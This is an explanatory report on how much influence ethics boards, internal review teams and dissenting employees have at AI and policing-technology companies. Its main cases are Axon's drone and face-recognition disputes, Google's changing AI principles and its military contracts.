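# Ethics boards, safety teams and employee dissent at AI companies under commercial and military pressure

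## What influence means for an ethics body or a dissenting employee

An ethics body is any board, committee or office that a company developing artificial intelligence appoints to judge whether it should do something, rather than whether it can. The body might check a hiring tool for racial bias, test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, or advise on a contract with an army. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do such work and dates the start of this work at most technology companies to 2018. Staff outside these bodies also try to change company decisions through dissent, which means any open disagreement, such as petitioning, resigning, refusing work or talking to reporters.

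An ethics body or a dissenting employee has influence when the company acts differently because of them, for example by dropping a contract, delaying a release, or adding a condition.

The money at stake in such decisions has grown enormously since 2018. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and did not exist then, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its recent sales scaled up to a full year came to $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company had also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, and under some of those agreements it must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Commitments on that scale leave a company less room to turn away a large customer. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026)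 reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion.

Military work has become harder to leave. Google gave up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after employees protested in 2018. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), Google's later Project Nimbus contract with the Israeli government prevents it from withdrawing services. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI suppliers to accept any lawful use.

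### Kinds of ethics body and kinds of dissent

| Body | What it is | Where it tends to enter a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside advisory board | A group, mostly of outsiders, whose opinions the company is free to ignore | Whenever managers choose to ask |
| Internal review committee | Managers and specialists who compare single projects or contracts with company policy | Between the proposal and the executive decision |
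| Responsible-AI team | Employees who review products for harms such as bias, surveillance or misuse | During design and shortly before launch |
| Safety team | Employees who test and reduce the risk that advanced models cause severe harm or escape their developers' control | During training and before release |
| Board committee or trust | Directors who oversee the executives, or trustees with power over who the directors are | Above the executives, often once they have framed the choice |

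An ethics body's decision rights are a better guide to its power than its name. A decision right is the formal power to stop, delay or attach conditions to a project, contract or release, and one committee may have it while another with the same title does not.

Some powers are large but indirect. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove directors who together form a majority of the company's board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trustee who disliked a particular contract would have to work through those directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns.

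Employees can take a concern to a manager or an ethics hotline, which keeps the matter inside the company. A petition shows managers how many colleagues agree, and a public statement brings in customers, reporters and legislators. Employees can also refuse to work on a project while trying to keep their jobs, or resign and give up any say in what comes next. A union can bargain over the same grievance year after year. Any of these actions can lead to retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion.

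### From proposal to signature

A contract generally starts with a salesperson and a customer. Engineers estimate what the work would take, commercial staff set a price and lawyers draft terms. In many companies, the proposal goes to reviewers only after these steps. The reviewers may include security staff and a responsible-AI team as well as an ethics committee. An executive weighs their comments against the revenue and decides. If the deal is big enough, the board hears of it too. Once the contract is signed, each renewal, extension or new use that nobody discussed at the start is a fresh decision that may or may not go back through review.

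A model release follows a similar course. Researchers propose a training run, the safety team tests early and finished versions, and executives choose a release date. Many people inside and outside the company may have planned around that date before the last test results arrive.

Companies can also decide some questions before anyone makes a proposal. A red line is a use that a company says in advance it will not allow. A safety framework is a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do if it finds them. Such rules shift the burden of argument to the executive, who has to explain why a rule does not apply to a particular sale. Otherwise, a reviewer would have to persuade the executive to give up the sale.

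### One contract, four tests

Four questions help judge whether an ethics body or a dissenting employee can change a company's decision. Do they learn of the decision in time? Can they stop or delay it? Would management face serious consequences for overruling them? After opposing management, would the body continue to exist, or the employee keep their job?

Suppose a company prohibits the use of its models to choose targets for attack. A defence ministry offers it $300 million over three years for a system that sorts drone footage and flags vehicles. Sales staff open talks in January, and the lawyers settle a draft contract in April. The company's review committee receives the draft in May, and the chief executive plans to sign on 1 June. The committee fears that the list of flagged vehicles will become a list of targets.

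The ethics body has found out late. In January, the sales staff could easily have written a ban on targeting into the first outline. By May, adding one means reopening a settled text, and the finance department has already included the revenue in its forecasts. Responsible-AI staff often describe this kind of time pressure. In studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, these staff had to fit their checks into schedules that product teams had set, and some managed only a surface-level look for bias.

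The committee's charter determines whether it can stop or delay the deal. If the charter requires the committee's approval before the company signs, the committee can hold the contract for three weeks while engineers find out how the ministry would use the flags. If the charter only allows the committee to advise, the chief executive can sign on 1 June despite its recorded objection.

A company may still have something to lose by overruling an adviser. The chief executive might have to give the board written reasons for rejecting the committee's advice, and those reasons would look bad later if the system chose targets. Employees can harm the company's plans without any formal rights. If forty of the sixty engineers able to build the system refuse to work on it, the delivery date slips, and the company will then weigh that loss against $300 million. Pi and colleagues, who examined 43 publicly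 contested uses of AI, found that institutions compare what they would lose by giving way with what they would lose by holding out, and that this calculation can matter more than how visible the protest is. They attribute the failure of the Nimbus protests to Google's contractual obligations and business interests.

If the committee wins and the ministry buys elsewhere, we can judge the committee's survival the following year by whether it still has its chair, its budget and defence contracts to review. If management has quietly routed those contracts to another office, the committee has lost its role despite winning the case. For an employee, survival means keeping the job and the prospect of promotion. The studies in Deng and colleagues' review describe many responsible-AI posts as fragile and insecure, which gives their holders a reason to raise few objections.

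A good result on one of the four tests does not make up for a bad result on another. For example, a veto over contracts is useless to a committee that learns of them only after they are announced. Survival is perhaps the easiest test to misread, since a committee may have lasted ten years by never opposing anything.

### Decoupling and ethics washing

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic explanation for why a company would set up and keep a body that fails these tests. They argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many offices and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. The office brings legitimacy, which brings money and support, whether or not the office improves the work.

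When the rules that go with the office interfere with the work, enforcing them strictly would slow production, but the organisation would lose legitimacy if it abolished the office. So it keeps the formal structure on paper and makes decisions without it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They argue that the arrangement stays stable because goals are vague, managers leave the specialists alone, and nobody inspects results closely, since inspection would document the gap between the formal structure and actual practice. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with it and take credentials at face value. An ethics committee that reports how many projects it reviewed, but never how many it changed, would fit the pattern well.

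All of this can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff in such organisations mostly act in good faith and work hard to make things work. Their paper proposes a theory and illustrates it with examples, many from schools and hospitals, where output is hard to judge. Customers can judge the products AI companies sell, so the theory may fit the companies' engineering poorly. It fits their ethics bodies better, because an ethics body's output is the harm it prevents, which is hard to judge.

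Survey evidence from ordinary large companies points the same way. *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, 2013), a reprinted study, covered 254 of the largest US firms. Ninety-eight percent addressed ethics in some formal document. Just over half had a single officer responsible for ethics, but more than half of those officers spent at most a tenth of their time on it. Fifty-one percent of firms never used outsiders to help evaluate their ethics programme. About half had a telephone line for questions and complaints, and a quarter of those lines received at most one call a month per 10,000 employees, according to the University of Delaware's *How serious is big business about ethics*. Only 26% of the firms approached replied, and the survey did not measure whether the programmes worked. Still, most respondents were the officers in charge of ethics, who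 had little reason to understate their own programmes.

The same three researchers found in a companion paper, *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999), that outside pressure tended to produce programmes that a company could easily decouple from its business. Commitment from top managers could produce those too, but it could also produce programmes that were part of ordinary work. If the same holds for AI companies, an ethics board announced the week after a scandal will probably have little effect on the company's ordinary work.

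Critics of technology companies use a harsher term, ethics washing. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies it to ethics that serves the company's reputation but binds nobody. The term accuses a company of putting on a show, whereas decoupling can happen without any intent to deceive. Decoupling can even start below the executive level. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), on product managers who work with generative AI, traces some of it to unclear roles and misaligned incentives. An executive may sincerely support a policy that a product manager never applies because their bonus depends on the launch date.

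Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned against the opposite mistake of treating ethics as only a cover for bad conduct, and so dismissing moral reasoning along with the boards that misuse its name. The warning also applies to evidence, because someone who has already decided that every ethics body is a façade has no reason to test whether one has influence.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes another possibility, in which oversight keeps its formal place but loses practical influence as competition speeds up. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that the ethics structures at all four were more visible than powerful. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. One researcher coded public documents and chose the companies partly because they had already had public controversies over governance or dissent.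 Frimpong counts even Microsoft, which had less visible conflict, as an illustration of the thesis, so it is hard to see what would have counted against it.

Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies provides stronger evidence. Recent studies describe more formal policies, compulsory checklists and oversight boards than earlier ones did. Yet more than 120 of the 161 report that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which if anything makes this unflattering finding easier to believe. Formal structure has grown while resources have lagged behind, but a review of many companies cannot show how far any single one has decoupled the two.

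### Why influence is hard to measure

Judging a body's influence requires knowing what the company would have done without it, which outsiders rarely get to see. In the invented case, a committee that heard in January could have settled the wording informally, with no objection on file, no delay and no news story. A committee can have even more influence, and leave even less evidence of it, when sales staff stop proposing what they know it will refuse. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their 43 cases include only disputes and responses that became public, and leave out measures that companies took internally. The public record therefore contains many fights, and many of them probably started because a quieter route had failed.

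A company that backs down after a protest may give another reason for doing so. Managers who admit that a petition worked encourage more petitions, so they have a motive to cite cost or strategy, though sometimes that is the real reason. Pi and colleagues found that disputes ended quickly where the harm was immediate and plainly traceable to an institution that also had an easy alternative, as when the British government withdrew an algorithm for grading school-leavers in 2020. The government faced protest and had an easy alternative, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. A company may also overstate its ethics committee's influence by crediting it with refusing a deal that was never going to make money. Weaver and colleagues declined to infer why firms had ethics programmes from what executives said about them, partly because some motives sound better than others.

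Most named accounts from inside AI companies come from people who have left. They know things that nobody else will disclose, but they tend to have left after losing an argument. Colleagues who won their arguments still work there and are bound to confidentiality. Academic interviews reach some of those colleagues. Of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review, 106 relied mainly on interviews, three used contextual inquiry (watching and questioning people as they work), and two ran controlled experiments. Interviewers commonly promise anonymity, so readers can seldom match a complaint to a particular contract or release.

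Missing records are also ambiguous. Meyer and Rowan would expect a decoupled organisation to avoid collecting evidence on whether its ethics body changes anything, but an ordinary company also keeps its contract negotiations secret. The most useful evidence is dated records, such as minutes, court papers or successive drafts, that show a proposal before and after somebody objected. Where no such records exist, the next best evidence is matching accounts from both sides of the dispute.

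## Outside advisory boards at AI and weapons companies

Members of outside advisory boards are often academics, campaigners or former officials. The boards have no veto, so their influence depends on seeing plans early and on the trouble they can cause by objecting in public. Arms companies usually rely on compliance offices to check whether a sale is legal, and they rarely ask outsiders whether a product should exist.

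Axon, an Arizona company, makes the Taser electric stun weapon and is the dominant supplier of body cameras to US police. It set up an AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board in 2018. The board's history is unusually easy to follow because its members published their working rules in 2019 and explained in 2022 why most of them were leaving.

### How Axon's board worked

Axon chose the first members of its AI ethics board itself, with some consultation, according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Existing members suggested and approved the later ones. By mid-2019 the board had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers and people who had worked in law enforcement. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon approached had declined to join. About forty groups, including the ACLU and the NAACP, published an open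 letter asking the new board to reject real-time face recognition on body cameras outright, review all of Axon's digital products, and put people from heavily policed communities at the centre of its work.

Axon offered members of its advisory board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some refused the money or gave it away. It also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to staff the board and help prepare its report. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

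Members of Axon's advisory board could ask its engineers detailed questions, and reported that the company had never refused them information. The chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended their two-day meetings. The early meetings went less well because product presentations took up much of the time, and members once heard about a product shortly before they had to discuss it. Axon responded by sending briefings in advance and timing the meetings to fit its development schedule. Employees could take concerns to a designated board member or to an Axon manager outside the AI team's chain of command.

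Members of Axon's advisory board had signed limited non-disclosure agreements that let them discuss a technology once Axon had made it public. Anything still in development was confidential, and remained so if Axon never brought it to production. This tends to hide a board's best work, because members normally can't talk about a product that the company dropped on their advice.

Axon promised the board in writing that members could discuss any AI or police technology with substantial ethical risks while the company was considering the idea and again before launch, but it made no commitment about what would happen if they said no.

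### The 2019 advice on face recognition

The board spent more time on face recognition than on any other product. It concluded that face matching, which compares a face on camera with a database of known people, was too unreliable to justify using on body cameras. The technology performed poorly in real street conditions and made more errors with people of colour, women and the young. The members asked Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products. They would reconsider only if the technology became far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups, and they did not say it would be acceptable even then.

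Smith partly agreed to the board's request that Axon not develop face-matching products for its body cameras. He promised that Axon would not be "commercializing" the technology "at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, later pointed out that Axon had continued to research it.

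It's hard to say how much difference the advice made. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and the board noted that camera batteries could not support continuous face scanning through a shift. Axon was therefore giving up a feature it couldn't yet fully deliver. Its closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, also held back from using body cameras to identify people proactively, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado, and public pressure was pushing the whole industry the same way. Still, the board gave Axon a published reason to wait, and the company put no face matching on its cameras in the field for six years.

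### The Taser drone and the resignations

In spring 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use one only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Board members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls that a responsible trial would need and began work on a public report.

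On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Smith announced that Axon was developing a drone that could hit a target with a Taser from up to 40 feet away. The plan was much bigger than the one the board had rejected: Axon would station armed drones in schools and other public places and surround them with cameras streaming live video. The board had warned the company against that kind of constant surveillance for years. Axon's announcement, as reposted by UAS Vision, mentioned the board's vote.

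Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, quoted Smith as wanting "to begin a robust public discussion". Smith told the Associated Press that the drone could save lives and that people needed to hear the idea as part of the debate on school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Friedman replied that Axon had no need to bypass the board, since it would have nothing ready for a couple of years even on its own best timeline, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

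Before the announcement, members had pleaded with the company to pull back. On Sunday 5 June one of them, Wael Abd-Almageed, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were leaving the 12-member panel. Smith then said Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback", according to Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). The nine published their joint statement the next day. Only eight members had voted against the narrower trial, so at least one of the nine had not opposed it. But all nine believed that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them and ignored the values they had spent years arguing for.

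The order of events suggests that the resignations helped bring about the pause, but they weren't the only pressure on Axon. One of EFF's lawyers had been on the board, and EFF (2022) thanked both the people who resigned and the members of the public who had complained on social media. Axon also gave up little by pausing if the drone was years from sale. It seems clear that the 8–4 vote had not held Smith back, and that he changed course within days once members were leaving and the public was objecting.

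### What Axon has done since

Axon replaced the board in 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. The council gives its views on "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. The old board couldn't examine everything either, but Axon had promised to bring it any technology with substantial ethical risks. The council still exists, and Axon (2026) cited its guidance in October when announcing a new body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The announcement mentioned alerts for escalating conflicts but did not name face recognition as a feature.

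Axon has since gone much further into drones. In July 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which carry a device as loud as a semi-automatic rifle to disorient people. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that former board members were worried about Axon's plans to keep developing weaponised drones. By then, the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. In November 2026 Axon announced that it would invest another $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio, raising its stake by about 20 percentage points. It would also become Skydio's exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The two companies work together on drones that respond to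 emergencies. Axon does not appear to have put a Taser-armed drone on sale.

An advisory board can at most restrain the company that appointed it, and other suppliers have moved into schools in the meantime. CBS News reported in *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) that schools in three states would have such drones in the coming academic year.

Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025 with a trial in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 police officers wore cameras, and the police compared the footage with watch lists of about 7,000 people who were wanted on serious warrants or marked as dangerous. Officers received no alerts, and staff checked the matches afterwards. Another company, Corsight AI, supplied the software, according to the R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), which described Edmonton's police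 as the first force in the world to try such cameras. The provincial privacy commissioner received the force's privacy assessment only on the day the police announced the trial.

Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch and said the technology had become significantly more accurate since 2019. That may well be true, but the second of the board's two conditions was equal performance across races. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can still disproportionately reduce accuracy for darker-skinned people, so by its own account it had not met that condition. Friedman asked Axon to publish its evaluations.

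The civil rights groups had taken a firmer position in 2018, arguing that no safeguard could make live face recognition on body cameras acceptable. The board's conditional advice was easier for Axon to accept in 2019, but it also let the company decide for itself, once the board had gone, that enough had changed.

### Google's council and DeepMind Health's reviewers

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who would meet four times that year to discuss how to apply the company's AI principles to problems such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Critics also objected to another member, the head of a drone company. A third, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti,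 declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

Google's council never gave any advice that could be judged. Google had chosen all eight members, and employees fought over the choice before the council had done any work that could be cited in its defense. Axon also had trouble with its board's membership, but it had a year to add people the existing members trusted before the board published anything.

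DeepMind, which had made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google in 2014, tried a more open model in its health division. In 2016 it appointed a panel of independent reviewers under Julian Huppert, a former member of the British parliament. The reviewers could question staff, commission outside audits from their own budget, and publish an annual report, but they could not block a project.

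The reviewers also arrived after the most important decision, DeepMind's 2015 agreement to receive patient records from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, for an app that warns doctors of kidney injury. The records covered about 1.6 million patients, and Britain's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the trust had broken the law in sharing them. In their 2018 report the reviewers pressed DeepMind on how it would keep its promises if Alphabet, Google's parent company, later told it to break them. That November DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move into Google, and the panel ended. The reorganisation is enough to explain this without any wish to silence the reviewers, but it left them unable to follow up the question they had raised a few months earlier.

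### Designing a stronger board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, divide the design of an ethics board into five questions about its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They list options for each and discuss how the choices affect a board's ability to reduce risk. The following comparison applies the five questions to the three cases.

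| Design question | Axon's board, 2018–2022 | Google's council, 2019 | DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2016–2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is it responsible for? | Advice on new AI and policing products | Advice on applying Google's AI principles | Scrutiny of one division |
| What is its legal structure? | A company panel with staff from a university centre | A company panel | A company panel |
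| Who sits on it? | Axon's first choices, then people the members proposed | Eight people chosen by Google | People chosen by DeepMind |
| How does it decide, and is the decision binding? | Consensus or a vote, not binding | Not binding | Published findings, not binding |
| What resources does it have? | Fees, staff and access to engineers | Four planned meetings, none held | A budget for outside audits |

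A binding vote would have stopped the narrow drone trial in 2022, but it might not have stopped Smith's announcement, which concerned a different plan that the board had never voted on. The choice of which actions need the board's consent therefore matters as much as whether its votes are binding. Axon announced an idea, ran a field trial and bought a drone maker, and a board that approves only product launches would have had no say in any of these. A stronger charter would cover public announcements, trials on members of the public, and acquisitions in areas where the board has already objected.

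Legal structure affects what happens once the relationship between a company and its advisory body breaks down. None of the three bodies could continue once the company no longer wanted it. The work of Axon's board remained available because the Policing Project, a separate institution, kept it online in *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. More money would not have saved Google's council. DeepMind Health's reviewers had the best resources of the three for checking the company's claims, but they had no say over who owned the division.

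### Whether a board without a veto is worth having

The people who resigned from Axon's board still credited it with keeping face recognition out of Axon's products, getting Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media, and winning the company's support for legislation on licence plate readers. They also valued seeing what a police supplier was thinking of building, because they could use that knowledge to warn legislators and the public. Outsiders can't easily check how much of this Axon would have done anyway. The social media tool is probably the best evidence of the board's influence, since the members describe Axon withdrawing an actual product rather than promising not to make one.

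Critics can also use a board's public record after the board is gone. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reported that when Edmonton's police began their trial, a critic writing in the Edmonton Journal used the board's 2019 conclusion to argue against Axon. Because of the board, campaigners could quote advice that Axon had asked for and accepted, instead of having to argue from general principles.

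A company also borrows credibility from its advisers, who can publicly withdraw it. When nine well-known experts announced that they had "lost faith" in Axon, their reputations made their objection to a drone more newsworthy than it would have been from unknown critics. Advisory boards have no veto, so much of their influence comes from the threat of such an announcement. The threat works best while the company still needs the advisers' good name, and the members can carry it out only once.

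Critics reply that the company's reputation benefits immediately, while the public has to wait to see whether the advice makes any difference. Many of the advocates Axon invited in 2018 declined to join, some because of the non-disclosure agreements. They gave up access to Axon's plans but kept the freedom to oppose face recognition unconditionally. Those who joined got that access and seem to have used it well for some years. After they resigned, Axon could appoint a new council with a narrower task and continue to describe its products as having independent ethical guidance. By the time of the Edmonton trial, Friedman was questioning Axon through a reporter.

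## Internal ethics reviews and responsible-AI teams

Employees who review their own company's projects can sometimes stop a product that an outside board such as Axon's could only object to. They see plans that outsiders never hear about, and reviewers at Google, Microsoft and IBM have turned down paying customers. However, internal reviewers work for the executives whose projects they judge, and those executives can rewrite the rules or close the team.

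### From referral to decision

Microsoft set up an ethics committee in 2017, and Google and IBM followed in 2018, according to Claims Journal (2021). Google's reviewers judge projects against its AI Principles, a list of commitments it published in June 2018. Any team can ask them for advice, and they also look through new research papers and product ideas, according to Google's outline of the process. They work out which principles a project raises, estimate the scale of its benefits and harms, and consult specialists in privacy, security and fairness. They also use Google's decisions in similar cases as precedents. They can decide that Google shouldn't pursue the project. If a project might affect several products, a council of senior executives decides.

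Google had carried out more than 100 internal ethics reviews by the end of 2018, according to 9to5Google. Some teams had to explain a model's limitations more clearly to make misuse less likely. Google put a general-purpose face recognition service on hold.

Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI to businesses and governments, set up two review processes of its own, one for products and one for early-stage customer deals. A deal review can take place before lawyers have settled the contract's text. Google Cloud admitted that Google's AI principles "rarely give us direct answers", so reviewers spent most of their effort interpreting them.

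Microsoft defines more precisely than Google which projects need a review. Staff must report a project to its Office of Responsible AI if the system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Google's outline relies more on teams asking for advice and on reviewers finding the projects that teams don't bring to them. Microsoft's office can consult specialists from research and engineering, attach conditions, or pass hard cases to senior executives. In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft counted more than 900 referrals since 2019, about a third of them in 2023, but the count doesn't show how many projects were refused.

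### What reviewers have turned down

In September 2020 Google Cloud considered using AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. It turned the client down after weeks of discussion because the system could perpetuate racial and gender biases. A Reuters investigation carried in Insurance Journal's *INSIGHT* (2021) reported several similar decisions. Google had blocked new features for analysing emotions, Microsoft had restricted software that mimics voices, and IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced face recognition system. Panels of executives or other leaders made these decisions.

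Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that the company had refused to supply face recognition to a California law enforcement agency that wanted to scan everyone its officers pulled over. He said it had agreed to supply the technology to a prison, where it thought the setting limited the risk.

Reuters relied on interviews with the companies' AI ethics chiefs, who had good reason to mention their successes. The companies also said that acting responsibly was in their financial interest. A biased lending system could have led to lawsuits, so a cautious lawyer might have refused the same deal. Still, the reviewers heard about the lending project in time and Google gave up a customer, which is more than Axon's board achieved with its vote on the drone trial.

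Reviewers can also begin discussing a technology before there is a product to reject. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) reported that IBM's AI Ethics Board had begun to discuss implants and wearables that connect brains to computers.

### What Google promised not to build

Google published its AI principles on 7 June 2018, after months of controversy over Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that the company would refuse many kinds of weapons and surveillance work. Google's *AI Principles* (2018) lists seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue. In February 2025, Google replaced these with three broad tenets and no list of excluded applications, as it announced in *Responsible AI*.

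| Subject | 2018 text | February 2025 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | No weapons or other technology whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No separate rule |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No separate rule |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Work must stay consistent with widely accepted principles |
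| Other material risks of harm | Proceed only if benefits substantially outweigh risks, with safety constraints | Assess whether benefits substantially outweigh potential risks |
| Kind of work | Consider whether Google supplies a general-purpose tool or a custom one | Consider whether the work is bespoke or uses widely available technology |

The list had some effect while it lasted. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been decisive. Detrick (2018) noted that Google pulled out only four days before bids were due. Some people asked why the same principles allowed Google to keep working on a censored search engine for China.

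### Bans and balances

Reviewers who apply a ban only have to decide whether a project belongs to the forbidden category, so under the 2018 text they could reject a weapon without estimating how much good it might do. If they have to weigh benefits against harms, they must estimate both, and people who want the project can dispute either estimate.

Suppose reviewers approve a project only when its benefit is more than *k* times its harm, with *k* above 1 because the benefit must "substantially" outweigh the harm. They set *k* at 3 and score a targeting system's harm at 10, so its benefit must exceed 30. They score the benefit at 20 and reject the system. One executive then argues that they have undervalued national security and that the benefit is really 40. Another argues that a competitor will sell the same system anyway, so Google's involvement adds only 5 units of harm and the benefit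 needs to exceed only 15. Either argument is enough to reverse the decision, and either might be correct, but neither would matter under a ban on weapons.

A ban is also easier for other people to use. Sales staff know not to pursue deals it prohibits, and an employee can cite it without knowing the contract's secret details. But a ban may draw the line in the wrong place. A ban on weapons could exclude a system that shoots down incoming missiles, even if that system would save many lives.

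Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2025 announcement, denies that Google has abandoned its principles. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He argued that many companies now offer capable models, that democratic values are under threat, and that Google should help where it is unusually capable, such as in defending against cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and said Google had "the right committees" and the right senior people to work through the trade-offs.

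Two months later, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis about Google's promise, made when it bought DeepMind in 2014, that the military would never use DeepMind's technology. Hassabis replied that "nothing's changed about our principles", saying the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

Alexander Matt Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over its military work, objected that this isn't a principle. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he wrote that people fix a principle beforehand so that they can't argue their way around it when a tempting case comes up. He also argued that Hassabis could not both remove the prohibitions and say that nothing had changed.

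Hassabis is right that the weighing test is old. The 2018 text included it twice, in the first objective and as the first item on the list of applications Google wouldn't pursue. But in 2018 a project also had to satisfy the items on weapons and surveillance, and it no longer does, so Turner is clearly right that the principles changed. Whether they changed for the worse is harder to judge, because it depends on how often a fixed rule would block something worthwhile and how far one trusts the committees that now decide.

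Hassabis has doubts about committees too. In a passage Turner quotes from *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, he says that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing" in a crisis, and that lines drawn years in advance will probably be in the wrong places. He concluded that it was better to earn trust inside Google and take part in its decisions. Turner replies that a person in that position faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and a financial stake in the company.

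### The drone-swarm contest

Google still pulled out of one military project after the list was removed. In early 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Its entry was among the successful ones, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government it was dropping out. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026).

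Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing" for its withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. In a longer version of the story, reposted in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a company spokesperson said Google had decided not to bid so that it could focus on work where its models are most effective. The spokesperson didn't address questions about an ethics review. Several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed.

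The records show that a review took place before Google withdrew, but they don't establish why it withdrew. Google may have been short of engineers as well as uneasy about the work. It could also have had good reason to keep an ethical objection quiet, because the Pentagon was pressing AI suppliers to accept fewer restrictions.

The review also came only after Google had submitted its proposal. But dropping out probably cost Google little, because the whole prize fund was $100 million and Google says it evaluates hundreds of government opportunities a year. OpenAI, Palantir and xAI were among the companies chosen to compete, so the Pentagon could continue without Google.

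### Why the same review misses a general-purpose model

A reviewer could fairly easily classify the drone contest as weapons work from its description. Its organisers planned later stages on "target-related awareness and sharing" and on controlling drones from "launch to termination".

A reviewer can learn much less about intended uses from a licence for a general-purpose model. The same model might summarise repair logs for one officer and help another choose whom to attack. Nobody may have thought of the second use when the reviewer reads the contract, and the developer may never learn of it if the model runs on a classified network. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose", including classified work. Turner, who had joined a staff campaign against such a deal, asked how Google could weigh benefits against harms without knowing how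 the models would be used.

A Google spokesperson responded that providing access to its existing models does not amount to building custom ones. This distinction helps in judging how closely Google's engineers are involved, but is much less useful for estimating harm, because an officer can cause as much damage with a standard model as with a custom one.

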